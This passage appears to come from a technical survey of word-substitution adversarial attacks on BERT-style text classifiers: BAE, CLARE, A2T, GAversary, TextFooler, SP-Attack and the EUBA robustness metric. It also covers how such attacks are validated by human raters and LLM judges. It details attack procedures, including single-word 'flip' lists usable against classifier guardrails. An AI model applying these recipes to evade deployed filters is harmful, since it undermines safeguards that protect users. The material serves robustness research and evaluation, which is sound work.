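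BAE hides the word to be replaced and keeps BERT's 50 top predictions for the gap. In "the food was good", one of those predictions may be "bad". Garg and Ramakrishnan therefore required the same part of speech and a USE cosine similarity of at least 0.8, though neither check rules out antonyms. On MR, replacement alone reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, while TextFooler reduced it to 30.7% in their tests. When BAE could either replace or insert a word at each position, accuracy fell to 20.3%.

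*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which uses RoBERTa to fill gaps in a text. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words, for example changing "very good" to "excellent". At each step, the version in TextAttack compares possible edits across the whole text and makes the most damaging one that meets a USE threshold. This should take more queries than ranking the words in advance, but it doesn't tie the attack to a fixed order.

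In Xu and colleagues' tests on AG News, CLARE succeeded on 84.4% of texts, compared with 65.2% for TextFooler and 19.3% for BAE. Part of its advantage may come from using insertions and merges as well as word substitutions.

### Gradients instead of queries

According to *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021), some search methods run the classifier on tens of thousands of texts to find one adversarial example. That paper introduced A2T, an attack that requires little enough computation to run during training.

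A2T saves queries by ranking words with gradients, which it computes with the same backward pass used in fine-tuning. It first tries to replace the words whose embeddings affect the loss most. Ranking all the words takes one forward and one backward pass, while TextFooler needs a query for each word. The ranking is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and swapping a word is a large change.

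After that, A2T works much like TextFooler. It tries words with similar counter-fitted vectors, but compares whole texts with a DistilBERT sentence encoder instead of USE. TextAttack also offers a variant of A2T that takes replacements from a masked language model.

### GAversary, a genetic search

An attack that changes words one at a time in a fixed order can miss combinations. Changing the first and third words in that order might flip the label even if changing the first three does not. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines the best of them. Alzantot and colleagues built such an attack in 2018, but it was slow. In Li, Ma and colleagues' comparison, it used 3,495 queries per AG News text and still left BERT with 51% accuracy.

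Singh and colleagues returned to the idea in 2026 with GAversary. It stores each altered text as a list of positions and replacement words. The first generation consists of texts with up to five random changes each. GAversary then repeats three steps:

1. It scores each altered text by the gap between the logits of the correct class and the wrong one. A smaller gap is better.
2. It picks pairs of parents, favouring those with better scores, and gives each child a random half, on average, of its parents' replacements.
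3. It mutates texts by picking a random word other than a stop word and replacing it.

To mutate a word, GAversary hides it and uses up to four words on either side to estimate which counter-fitted vector would fit the gap. It then picks, from the words nearest to that estimate, the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. The search stops when the classifier mislabels an altered text or after a set number of generations. GAversary uses no part-of-speech check or similarity threshold.

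Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T on BERT classifiers whose clean accuracy was 84.2% on MR and 95.1% on AG News:

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| MR | A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| MR | GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| AG News | BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| AG News | A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
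| AG News | GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary caused the most errors on both datasets, but it changed more words and had fewer constraints. Its average USE similarity was only slightly lower than that of the other two attacks. GAversary took 1,547 seconds on the MR test texts, compared with 1,484 for BAE and 400 for A2T.

The results don't show that a genetic search beats a good greedy one, because the comparison leaves out TextFooler, which is probably stronger. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler cut accuracy to 11.5% on MR and 12.5% on AG News. The classifiers differed, but the gap on AG News is about 60 points, even though TextFooler had to meet similarity thresholds and GAversary did not.

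The paper also reports the population size inconsistently, as 60 in one place and 20 in another. The attack often replaces names, for example changing Melbourne to other Australian cities. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in BAE and A2T, and suggest that future attacks detect names and leave them unchanged.

### Why the same attack gets different scores

TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of AG News texts in Hauser and colleagues' tests but on 65.2% in Xu and colleagues'. Much of the difference probably comes from how each group applied the similarity limit.

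The description of TextFooler is ambiguous about which text each altered version is compared with. Jin and colleagues describe a comparison with the original, but their pseudocode uses the version from the previous step. Hauser and colleagues found that the attack uses the previous version, which lets the text drift from the original. The usual USE threshold is a cosine of 0.878, or an angle of about 29 degrees. If each of three changes turned the vector by that much in the same direction, the final text would be 86 degrees from the original, with a cosine of 0.07.

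Hauser and colleagues measured the effect by running TextFooler on AG News with different constraints:

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum USE similarity | Compared with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original text | 25.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original text | 11.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original text | 7.5% |

The usual USE check therefore blocks very little. Comparing the altered text with the original, at the same threshold, cuts the success rate by 60 points. The minimum word similarity also varies, from 0.7 in Jin and colleagues' paper to 0.5 in the TextAttack version that Hauser and colleagues used.

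Xu and colleagues required a Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which would exclude many of the texts that had drifted, so a rate between 25.0% and 85.0% is expected. Sampling error can't explain the gap between the two studies, because Hauser and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts, which gives a margin of error of roughly two points. Differences between the classifiers may explain some of the gap, since Xu and colleagues trained theirs for longer, but neither study isolates the effect of training.

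Results on MR fit the same explanation. When Garg and Ramakrishnan ran TextFooler, BERT's accuracy fell from about 85% to 30.7%, and the altered texts had an average USE similarity of 0.90. In Jin and colleagues' runs, accuracy fell from about 85% to 11.5%, with an average similarity of 0.65.

Constraints can also change which attack looks strongest. Hauser and colleagues let BERT-Attack change up to 40% of the words and accepted any text with a USE cosine of at least 0.2. It succeeded on 79.4% of AG News texts. When they also required a word similarity of at least 0.5, its success rate fell to 20.7%, while PWWS's fell from 65.0% to 16.4% and BAE's from 14.3% to 0.3%. The masked model's suggestions fit the sentence, but few are close to the original word by this measure. A high success rate may therefore reflect loose constraints rather than an especially weak classifier.

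When the settings match, the results can agree closely. Hauser et al. and Singh et al. ran BAE through TextAttack on AG News, five years apart and against different BERT classifiers, and both found a success rate of 14.3%. Anyone comparing a new classifier with published ones should therefore use the same version of the attack and the same thresholds, and rerun the attack on a vanilla classifier as a reference.

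## Checking that the altered text is a fair test

An attack succeeds when the classifier's label changes, but the change is an error only if the correct label stayed the same. The attack program can't check this, so several research groups have asked people to read the altered texts. Some found that more than 90% of the texts kept their label, while others found that fewer than 5% kept their meaning. Much of this gap exists because the groups asked their readers different questions.

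### Meaning, label and naturalness

Suppose a sports report contains the sentence "The striker scored twice in the final" and an attack replaces "twice" with "Linux". Any reader would notice that the sentence no longer makes sense. But the report is still about sport, so a classifier that now labels it "science and technology" is wrong.

Sentiment is easier to change by swapping words. In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and a person might too. In another of their examples, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is arguably still praise but doesn't sound like something a reviewer would write.

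Measuring a classifier's errors requires only that the altered text keep its correct label. Preserving the meaning is usually a stricter requirement. Naturalness matters when the text also has to get past a person. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, point out that a phishing email in awkward English may pass a filter but deceive nobody. Morris and colleagues note, however, that people who download a pirated document may not care that someone has altered it.

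### Ratings of single replacements

Hauser and colleagues tested whether the replacements made by four attacks on BERT preserve meaning. They took 100 replacements from each attack and showed each one inside a fragment of the text, with the changed word highlighted. Five crowd workers rated the claim "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 means "somewhat agree" and 6 means "agree". For another 100 replacements per attack, ten workers saw only the original word and its replacement.

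| Attack | Average rating in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context | Above 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 0% | 3% | 2% |

TextFooler did best of the four, but only 24% of its replacements scored above "somewhat agree" in context. BAE scored worst, although it had the strictest limit on sentence similarity.

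PWWS takes its replacements from a dictionary of synonyms, yet its ratings dropped when workers saw the context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found a likely reason. PWWS ignores which sense of a word the text uses. For instance, it could replace "recommend" with "urge" in "I highly recommend it". They examined 26,600 replacements in AG News texts and found that 20.2% matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of another sense. They used a program to identify the senses, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

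The crowd ratings are noisy too. In a trial run, many workers agreed that swapping "good" and "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning, as well as test questions for the word pairs to screen out careless workers. With 100 replacements per attack, the 24% also has a margin of error of about 8 points.

### From one word to a whole text

Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid texts as

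P(valid) = Σ p(i) × q^i,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words and *q* is the chance that a single replacement is valid. With *q* at 24%, one change is valid 24% of the time, two are both valid 5.8% of the time, and three are all valid 1.4% of the time. The estimate came to about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

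The 4% is plausible given how many words TextFooler changes. When Hauser and colleagues ran it on the AG News training texts, only 11% of its adversarial examples differed from the original by one or two words. Even if those all had one change and the rest had exactly three, the formula would give only 3.9%.

The formula assumes that replacements in the same text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. Some texts probably contain many words with good synonyms and others few, so valid replacements would tend to occur together. In the extreme case, either all the replacements in a text would be valid or none would, and 24% of texts would be valid however many words changed. That is the highest possible share if each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid. The share could be higher if attacks that change few words also choose better replacements.

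Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too high. They expect readers to be less forgiving of several changes than of one. They also note that most of the attacks choose the most similar candidate for the final replacement, so earlier replacements are probably worse than average. But a one-word attack's only replacement is also its final one, so 24% may be too low for those attacks.

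Ratings of whole texts suggest that the true figure lies between the estimate and the ceiling. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a competition to fool text classifiers. In manual scoring, 11% of the entry's altered texts were judged to preserve the meaning, compared with about 15% in the team's own review of a subset. The entry combined several attacks, so these results are only a rough check on the estimate for TextFooler.

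Dyrmishi and colleagues found that texts with more changed words preserved less of the original meaning, as the compounding estimate implies. But the number of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people gave the text its original label, so the 96% to 99% figure is weak evidence of how often the correct label changed. The title *BERT is Robust!* goes further than this evidence, because a classifier can still mislabel a text whose meaning has changed.

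### Correcting the similarity check

TextFooler's sentence check compares each altered version of a text with the previous version, so the text can drift away from the original. When Hauser and colleagues made the check use the original instead, the attack's success rate on AG News fell to 25.0%, from 88.8% with no sentence check, and the strictest thresholds lowered it to 7.5%. On Yelp, the rate was 91.4% with no sentence check, 49.2% with the comparison to the original, and 11.1% with the strictest thresholds.

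Morris and colleagues had already used human ratings to set thresholds. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. They avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", since people may call two long texts similar when only a few words differ. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28. To reach about 4, Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum word similarity to 0.90 and sentence similarity to 0.98, and they also added a grammar checker.

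| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |

Removing the limit on word similarity had the largest effect, raising the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence limit raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

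Strict thresholds also reject good replacements. Hauser and colleagues criticise the 0.90 and 0.98 limits because their workers had accepted some replacements with lower scores. A success rate of 7.5% therefore does not measure the share of texts that have a valid adversarial example. Some of the counted examples may be invalid, and the search may have missed valid ones.

It also matters whether the check comes during the search or after it. If about 4% of TextFooler's successes on AG News are valid, discarding the rest would leave valid examples for roughly 3% of the texts, while the search with the strictest thresholds succeeded on 7.5%. An attack stops once the label changes, so an unrestricted search may return a bad replacement even when a better one would also have worked.

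Loose similarity limits cause the same problem in newer work on large language models. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports an attack that always succeeded when the minimum cosine similarity was 0.80. A stricter check, which required each text to follow from the other, rejected 85.7% of those successes.

### Asking people for the label

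Xu and colleagues asked people whether the altered text still belonged to its original class. For their own attack, which changes exactly one word, the answer was yes in 87% of cases on AG News and 93% on MR. Hauser and colleagues' 24% for a single TextFooler replacement looks incompatible with this, but the studies differ in three ways:

- **The question.** Hauser and colleagues asked about meaning, and Xu and colleagues asked about the label. A news item can lose a fact and keep its topic.
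- **The sample.** Xu and colleagues' attack collects up to 50 altered versions that change the label and returns the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. The raters saw only that version, and only for texts on which TextFooler and CLARE had also succeeded.
- **The number of words.** Their attack changes one word, while most of TextFooler's examples change several.

The question probably matters most, at least on AG News. In the same study, 80% of TextFooler's examples on AG News kept their label, even though 83% of its successes there changed more than one word. On MR the figure was 69%, so the choice of attack made a larger difference.

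Xu and colleagues also asked about similarity in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their one-word changes averaged 4.02 on MR but 3.47 on AG News, barely above TextFooler's 3.40 and well below the 4 that Morris and colleagues proposed. The 87% on AG News is therefore compatible with Hauser and colleagues' low ratings for meaning.

Other studies have asked people to label TextFooler's examples. Jin and colleagues did so when they introduced the attack. *AdvExpander* (2020) used pairs of questions, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest study, with 378 participants, nine attacks and three sets of film and service reviews.

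| Study | Texts | Share given the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | MR | 92% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Film and service reviews | 85.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | AG News | 80% |
| *AdvExpander* | Question pairs | 71.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | MR | 69% |

The two MR results differ by more than chance would explain, given about 100 texts in each study. Jin and colleagues attacked an older network, not BERT. Xu and colleagues offered "not sure" as an answer and counted only "agree", which lowers the share. On question pairs, a small change can matter a lot. For example, TextFooler changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

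People also mislabel unaltered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants gave the listed label to 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of the texts altered by TextFooler, which was not significantly lower. The average across all nine attacks was 71.9%, with PWWS at 74.8% and BERT-Attack at 71.1%. BAE and CLARE scored 55.4% each, not much better than guessing between two labels. CLARE did far better in Xu and colleagues' study, at 83% on MR, but they counted only examples above a similarity limit, which may explain some of the difference.

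The participants suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the adversarial examples, compared with 21.4% of the originals. For TextFooler the figure was 61.5%, although most of its examples kept their label.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied the strictest test. It built a benchmark from 14 kinds of attack and kept a machine-made example only if at least four of five annotators chose its original label. About 90% of the machine-made examples failed. The voting rule alone doesn't explain this, because 74% would have passed if each annotator had independently chosen the original label 80% of the time. The collection included harder tasks than sentiment classification, and Wang, Xu and colleagues had already selected examples that fooled several models, which may favour texts whose correct label really had changed.

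Valid attacks do exist, however. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues (2021) found that people could write many substitutions that preserved the meaning and still fooled a classifier. The human-written examples were no more natural than those of the best programs, but people needed far fewer attempts.

### Language models as judges

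Having people read thousands of texts is slow, so recent studies also use language models. In *LBA* (2026), a study of five attacks that use only the classifier's predicted label, GPT-4o labelled altered texts that had fooled BERT. It gave the original label to 61–66% of these texts on MR and 73–87% on AG News. On unaltered texts, it scored 91.5% on MR and 89.4% on AG News.

Ten volunteers then labelled 50 altered texts per attack on MR and on IMDB. For every attack, their average was within about four points of GPT-4o's. This is encouraging, but the volunteers and GPT-4o judged texts from runs with different query limits, and similar averages don't show that they would agree on individual texts.

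GPT-4o also judged whether it could fully understand each text. On AG News it answered yes for only 10% to 16% of the texts, although most kept their label.

A language model can also compare the two versions directly. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes small edits to chatbot inputs, and uses Llama-3.3-70B to check whether the edits preserve the meaning. The model classified 74% of word-level edits, which include typos and dropped words as well as synonyms, as preserving it. These edits were not selected for their ability to fool a model, which may partly explain why the figure is so much higher than Hauser and colleagues' 24%.

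Tran also tested the judge on edits that deliberately changed the content, and the judge accepted only 15%. Without such a test, a high approval rate could mean that the judge approves nearly everything. Cosine similarity is a poor second check because it tends to correlate with the judge's verdicts. Tran instead used edit distance, which measures how much of the text changed.

A language model used to judge altered text can misread it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from attacks on chatbots and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Those judges had to decide whether a reply was harmful, which is harder than naming the topic of a news item. But they had done well on ordinary test sets, so a tester should check a judge on the kind of altered text it will assess.

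### A procedure for testers

The following steps combine the better practices from these studies. The sample sizes are a suggestion.

1. Decide before the attack which standard applies. To measure errors, require the same label. Add naturalness if the text must also convince a person.
2. Make the attack compare every version with the original text, and record the limits on word and sentence similarity.
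3. Draw about 200 successful examples at random, not the best-looking ones. Mix in 200 unaltered texts, plus a few whose label someone has deliberately changed.
4. Ask five people to choose a label from the full list, with "can't tell" as an option. Don't tell them the original label or show anyone both versions of a text.
5. Accept an example if at least four of the five choose the original label. Apply the same rule to the unaltered texts to see how many fail without any attack.
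6. If meaning matters, show both versions to other people, highlight the changed words and ask whether the change preserves the meaning.
7. To check more examples than people can read, give a language model the same questions. Compare its answers with theirs text by text before relying on it.
8. Multiply the attack success rate by the share of examples accepted. In Xu and colleagues' tests on AG News, TextFooler succeeded on 65.2% of texts and 80% of the rated examples kept their label, which gives about 52%.
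9. Resume the attack on texts whose examples failed the check, because it may find a valid substitution later in the search. Until then, the corrected rate probably understates the classifier's weakness.

With 200 examples and an acceptance rate of 80%, the margin of error is between five and six percentage points. A tester comparing two classifiers should repeat the check for each, since the share of valid examples may differ.

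## Measuring robustness to a single changed word

TextFooler, BAE and CLARE can change several words in a text, but many of their adversarial examples change only one. Xu and colleagues counted these one-word examples in their attacks on vanilla BERT classifiers, and the table shows them as a share of each attack's successes. The shares for SST-2 and HATE are the one-word success rate divided by the total success rate.

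| Dataset | TextFooler | BAE | CLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 17% | 36% | 39% |
| MR | 49% | 67% | 66% |
| SST-2 | 45% | 69% | 66% |
| HATE | 59% | 82% | 59% |

BAE's shares are high partly because it succeeds mainly on texts whose predicted labels are easy to change. BAE found one-word adversarial examples for 27.5% of all correctly classified MR texts, compared with 35.6% for TextFooler and 59.6% for CLARE. CLARE's figure includes single insertions and merges as well as substitutions.

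The true share of texts that one word can flip must be higher, because none of these attacks is designed to find one-word examples. TextFooler, for instance, keeps its first change even if the label stays the same. If changing the next word alone would have flipped the label, the resulting example still contains two changes.

Xu and colleagues also noticed that the same words kept reappearing in successful attacks. For example, inserting "online" into business news repeatedly made the classifier label it as technology news. An attacker who knows such a word can skip much of the search for one that works.

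### Earlier measures

An attack success rate doesn't show how widespread this weakness is. A text counts as one success whether only one substitute word can flip its predicted label or ten thousand can. Xu and colleagues write that they knew of no metric for robustness to single-word changes, although two other groups had worked on closely related ones.

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, measured how far the embeddings of chosen words can move before the label changes. Computing this distance exactly takes too long, so they calculated lower and upper bounds. For the lower bound, they calculated a range that must contain the classifier's outputs for every embedding within a given distance, and checked that the label stayed the same throughout. For the upper bound, they searched for a real word that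 changed the label.

For some film reviews, the lower bound was larger than the whole embedding space, which proves that no single replacement could change the label. But these were older networks with short embeddings. On SST, the average lower bound fell from 27.8% of the space's diameter with 5 numbers per word to 0.2% with 100. BERT-base uses 768 numbers per token, and the researchers left networks with attention to future work. A distance also covers points in the space that don't correspond to any word.

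Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, tested BERT by replacing single words with near-synonyms. They allowed five near-synonyms at each position, so a 20-word text has only 100 versions with one change, and a program can try them all. On a sample of 200 texts per dataset, one substitution flipped BERT's label for 20% of MR texts and 12.7% of IMDB texts. For the remaining texts, the test proves that none of the listed synonyms can change the label by itself, though words outside the list might.

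### Flip capability and single-word robustness

Xu and colleagues' two measures cover the classifier's whole vocabulary. Let x(1) to x(n) be the sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and w(1) to w(v) the words in its vocabulary. Let A(i, j) be 1 if replacing the word in at least one position of x(i) with w(j) makes the classifier label the sentence wrongly, and 0 if no such replacement does.

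The flip capability κ of a word is the share of sentences that it can flip:

κ(w(j)) = (1/n) × Σ A(i, j), with the sum running over all sentences *i*.

The single-word robustness ρ of a classifier is the share of pairs in which the word cannot flip the sentence at any position:

ρ = (1/(n × v)) × Σ (1 − A(i, j)), with the sum running over all sentences *i* and words *j*.

The two measures are linked by a simple theorem, which says that ρ equals one minus the average κ:

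ρ = 1 − (1/v) × Σ κ(w(j))

To prove it, start from the definition of ρ. There are n × v pairs, so the ones in the sum add up to n × v and

ρ = 1 − (1/(n × v)) × Σ A(i, j).

Now add up the A(i, j) word by word. By the definition of κ, the total for word *j* is n × κ(w(j)). Substituting this gives

ρ = 1 − (1/(n × v)) × Σ n × κ(w(j)),

and cancelling *n* gives the theorem.

Adding up the same entries sentence by sentence shows that 1 − ρ is also the average share of the vocabulary that can flip a sentence.

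Here is an invented example with three sentences and four words. A 1 means that the word can flip the sentence.

| Sentence and correct label | never | bland | superb | table | Share of words that flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A charming, funny film" (positive) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| "The cast is great" (positive) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| "A slow, dull story" (negative) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
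| κ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |

Eight of the 12 entries are 0, so ρ is 8/12, or 67%. The average κ is (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 1/3, and one minus 1/3 is again 67%.

An attack that could use all four words would flip every sentence, a success rate of 100%. Adding to the vocabulary a fifth word that flipped no sentences would raise ρ to 11/15, or 73%, but leave the success rate at 100%.

One of the flips in the table is correct. Replacing "great" with "bland" gives "The cast is bland", which is negative. The definitions of κ and ρ still count this flip, because they compare the classifier's answer with the original label.

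### Estimating the measures with EUBA

Xu and colleagues left punctuation marks and word pieces out of BERT's vocabulary, which reduced it to about 20,000 words. An MR text with 32 words therefore has 32 × 20,000 = 640,000 possible one-word changes. Their Efficient Upper Bound Algorithm (EUBA) tests only the changes most likely to flip the label. For each sentence, it works as follows:

1. It hides each word in turn behind BERT's blank marker, which gives 32 masked versions of a 32-word sentence.
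2. It runs each version through the classifier and calculates how the log probability of the correct label would respond to small changes in the marker's embedding. This is the gradient.
3. It uses the gradient to estimate the log probability for every word in the vocabulary at that position.
4. It sorts all the changes by this estimate and tests them on the classifier, starting with the lowest. It stops after *m* failures in a row.
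5. It then sorts the words by how many other sentences with the same label they have already flipped. It tests each one only at its most promising position and again stops after *m* failures in a row.

The estimate in step 3 is a first-order approximation, which treats the log probability as if it changed along a straight line:

u(w, k) = log p(k) + g(k) · (e(w) − e(mask))

Here p(k) is the probability of the correct label with position *k* masked, g(k) is the gradient, and e(w) and e(mask) are the embeddings of the word and the marker. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

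Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. Suppose also that masking "great" in "The cast is great" gives "positive" a probability of 0.90, whose natural logarithm is −0.105. Let the marker's embedding be (0, 0) and the gradient be (0.5, −2).

| Word | Embedding | Dot product | Estimate u | Estimated probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bland | (−0.4, 1.0) | −2.2 | −2.305 | 10% |
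| table | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.1 | −0.005 | 99.5% |

EUBA would test "bland" long before "table". With real embeddings, each estimate takes 768 multiplications, while testing a word requires a full pass through the network. As with A2T, the gradient gives a rough estimate of the effect of changing a whole word, so EUBA uses it only to order the tests.

EUBA counts a flip only after the classifier has given a wrong label, and it treats every pair it never tested as a failure, although some of those pairs would have flipped. Its estimate of κ is therefore never too high, and its estimate of ρ is never too low. If *m* were unlimited, both estimates would be exact.

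### Accuracy and cost compared with brute force

Xu and colleagues also computed the exact values for BERT by trying every word at every position in about 1,000 sentences per dataset. On one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, this took 197 hours for AG News (720 seconds per sentence) and 115 hours for MR (415 seconds per sentence).

| Dataset | Exact ρ | EUBA's upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.9% | 91.5% |
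| MR | 83.8% | 86.4% |

If the two columns refer to the same sentences, EUBA found about 93% of the flipping pairs on AG News and 84% on MR with its default setting of *m* = 512.

On MR, EUBA needed 12,242 queries per sentence, about a fiftieth of the 640,000 that brute force would take for a text of average length. If time scales with the number of queries, 1,000 sentences would take a little over two hours instead of 115 hours. The number of queries also depends on the classifier. If no word could flip the prediction for a sentence, EUBA would stop after 2 × 512 = 1,024 tests, plus the passes for the masked versions. Each success resets the count of failures, so a weak classifier takes longer to measure than a robust one.

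Xu and colleagues also tried two designs that required less computation. One tested each word only at its most promising position from the start. The other took the gradient from the original sentence without masking anything. Given the same amount of time, the full version came closer to the exact ρ than either.

The gap between the bound and the exact value may be larger for other classifiers. If a classifier's gradients are a poor guide to its weak points, EUBA will miss more flips and overstate its robustness. A tester comparing two classifiers by their bounds should therefore also compute the exact ρ for each on a small sample. Thirty AG News sentences would take about six hours at the speed Xu and colleagues report.

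### Exact results for BERT

The exact ρ of 90.9% on AG News means that an average word flips 9.1% of the sentences. On MR, the average is 16.2%.

Xu and colleagues found that 95% of the words in the vocabulary can each flip at least 6.5% of AG News sentences and at least 12.4% of MR sentences. This is probably because some sentences depend heavily on one word. Replacing the only word of praise in a short review with almost any other word could lose the positive label. κ includes this effect of removing the old word as well as the effect of adding the new one, so a κ of 6.5% doesn't show that the new word itself has any particular influence.

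The most powerful 0.1% of words, about 20 words, can each flip far more sentences, as many as 38.7% on AG News and 49.4% on MR. The AG News figure is probably the minimum for these words, not the maximum, because Xu and colleagues also give a κ of 49% for "Linux".

Chandler describes this result differently in MIT's news article about the study, writing that a tenth of a percent of the vocabulary "could account for almost half of all these reversals" in some applications. That is a share of all flips, whereas κ is the share of sentences that one word can flip. If "reversals" means flipping pairs, the exact values rule this out for both datasets. Even if every word in the top 0.1% flipped every MR sentence, those words would account for only 0.1 / 16.2, or 0.6%, of the pairs. On AG News, the limit would be 1.1%. The article's "almost half" is probably the 49.4% for MR.

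### SP-Attack

Xu, in *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, an MIT thesis from 2023, had already proposed an attack that replaces one word with a word of high flip capability. The later paper calls it SP-Attack, for "single-word perturbation". It first uses EUBA to estimate κ for the whole vocabulary and keeps the 50 words with the highest values. To attack a text, it then takes three steps:

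1. It forms every version of the text in which one of the 50 words replaces one of the original words. A 32-word text has 1,600 such versions.
2. It draws versions at random and tests them on the classifier until it has found 50 that change the label or has tried them all.
3. It scores the versions that changed the label and returns the best one.

The score combines similarity in meaning with fluency:

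score = 3 × cos(x′, x) − 20 × PPL(x′) / PPL(x)

The cosine compares the altered text x′ with the original *x*, using the Universal Sentence Encoder. PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model, here BERT, predicts the words of a text. Fluent text usually has a low perplexity. With these weights, fluency matters much more than similarity. Raising the cosine by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, but raising the perplexity ratio by 0.015 subtracts the same amount.

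Under the study's similarity limit of 0.8, SP-Attack was about as successful on vanilla BERT as CLARE, the strongest of the three multi-word attacks in the comparison:

| Dataset | SP-Attack | CLARE, any number of changes | CLARE, one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 84.4% | 32.6% |
| MR | 93.5% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| SST-2 | 82.1% | 87.5% | 57.6% |
| HATE | 92.1% | 83.6% | 49.0% |

On AG News, SP-Attack found a one-word change that fooled the classifier for about two and a half times as many texts as CLARE did. Changing one word would therefore have been enough for many of the texts in which CLARE changed several.

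Other encoders are also vulnerable to single-word changes. Across the four datasets, SP-Attack succeeded on 73.2% to 94.2% of texts against DistilBERT and on 68.1% to 86.1% against RoBERTa.

On MR, SP-Attack needed 470 queries per text on average, compared with 1,460 for CLARE. But estimating κ on 1,000 sentences first takes about 12 million queries, so SP-Attack's total falls below CLARE's only after roughly 12,400 texts. A tester could probably use fewer sentences, since picking 50 strong words doesn't require a precise κ for each. TextFooler would still need fewer queries per text, if the 166 that Jin and colleagues counted on MR are typical.

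The two stages also need different access to the classifier. EUBA needs its weights, as A2T does. Once the list of 50 words exists, anyone who can see the predicted labels can use it, because the similarity and fluency scores come from separate models. Xu and colleagues warn that an insider could compute the list and leak it. The owner of a guardrail should treat such a list as confidential.

### How a high ρ fits with a high success rate

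EUBA's estimate of ρ for BERT on AG News is 91.5%, but SP-Attack flipped the prediction on 82.7% of the texts. These figures are compatible because ρ is measured over pairs and the success rate over texts.

A ρ of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the vocabulary, or about 1,700 of roughly 20,000 words, can flip the classifier's label for an average sentence. An attacker needs only one of these words.

SP-Attack failed on 17.3% of texts, which is more than these numbers might lead us to expect. If each of 50 randomly chosen words had an independent 8.5% chance of flipping a given sentence, the chance that all 50 failed would be 0.915^50, or about 1%, and SP-Attack uses far stronger words. The similarity limit may explain some of its failures. The rest suggest that flips are concentrated in certain sentences, with many thousands of words able to flip some sentences and very few able to flip others.

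Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast with several changes per text. Their attack, which changed up to 25% of the words, succeeded against BERT on 89.9% of IMDB texts. They also replaced words at random, using the same near-synonyms and limit. For 90.66% of the texts, more than nine in ten of the random versions kept the correct label. Most texts therefore had versions that BERT misclassified, but these were rare among the possible versions, which helps explain why a classifier can do well on ordinary text and still fail against an attack that searches for them.

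ρ and the success rate can even rank datasets differently. The table shows EUBA's bounds for vanilla BERT on sentences from the training set and from the test set.

| Dataset | ρ, training sentences | ρ, test sentences | SP-Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.5% | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| MR | 86.4% | 77.2% | 93.5% |
| SST-2 | 74.7% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
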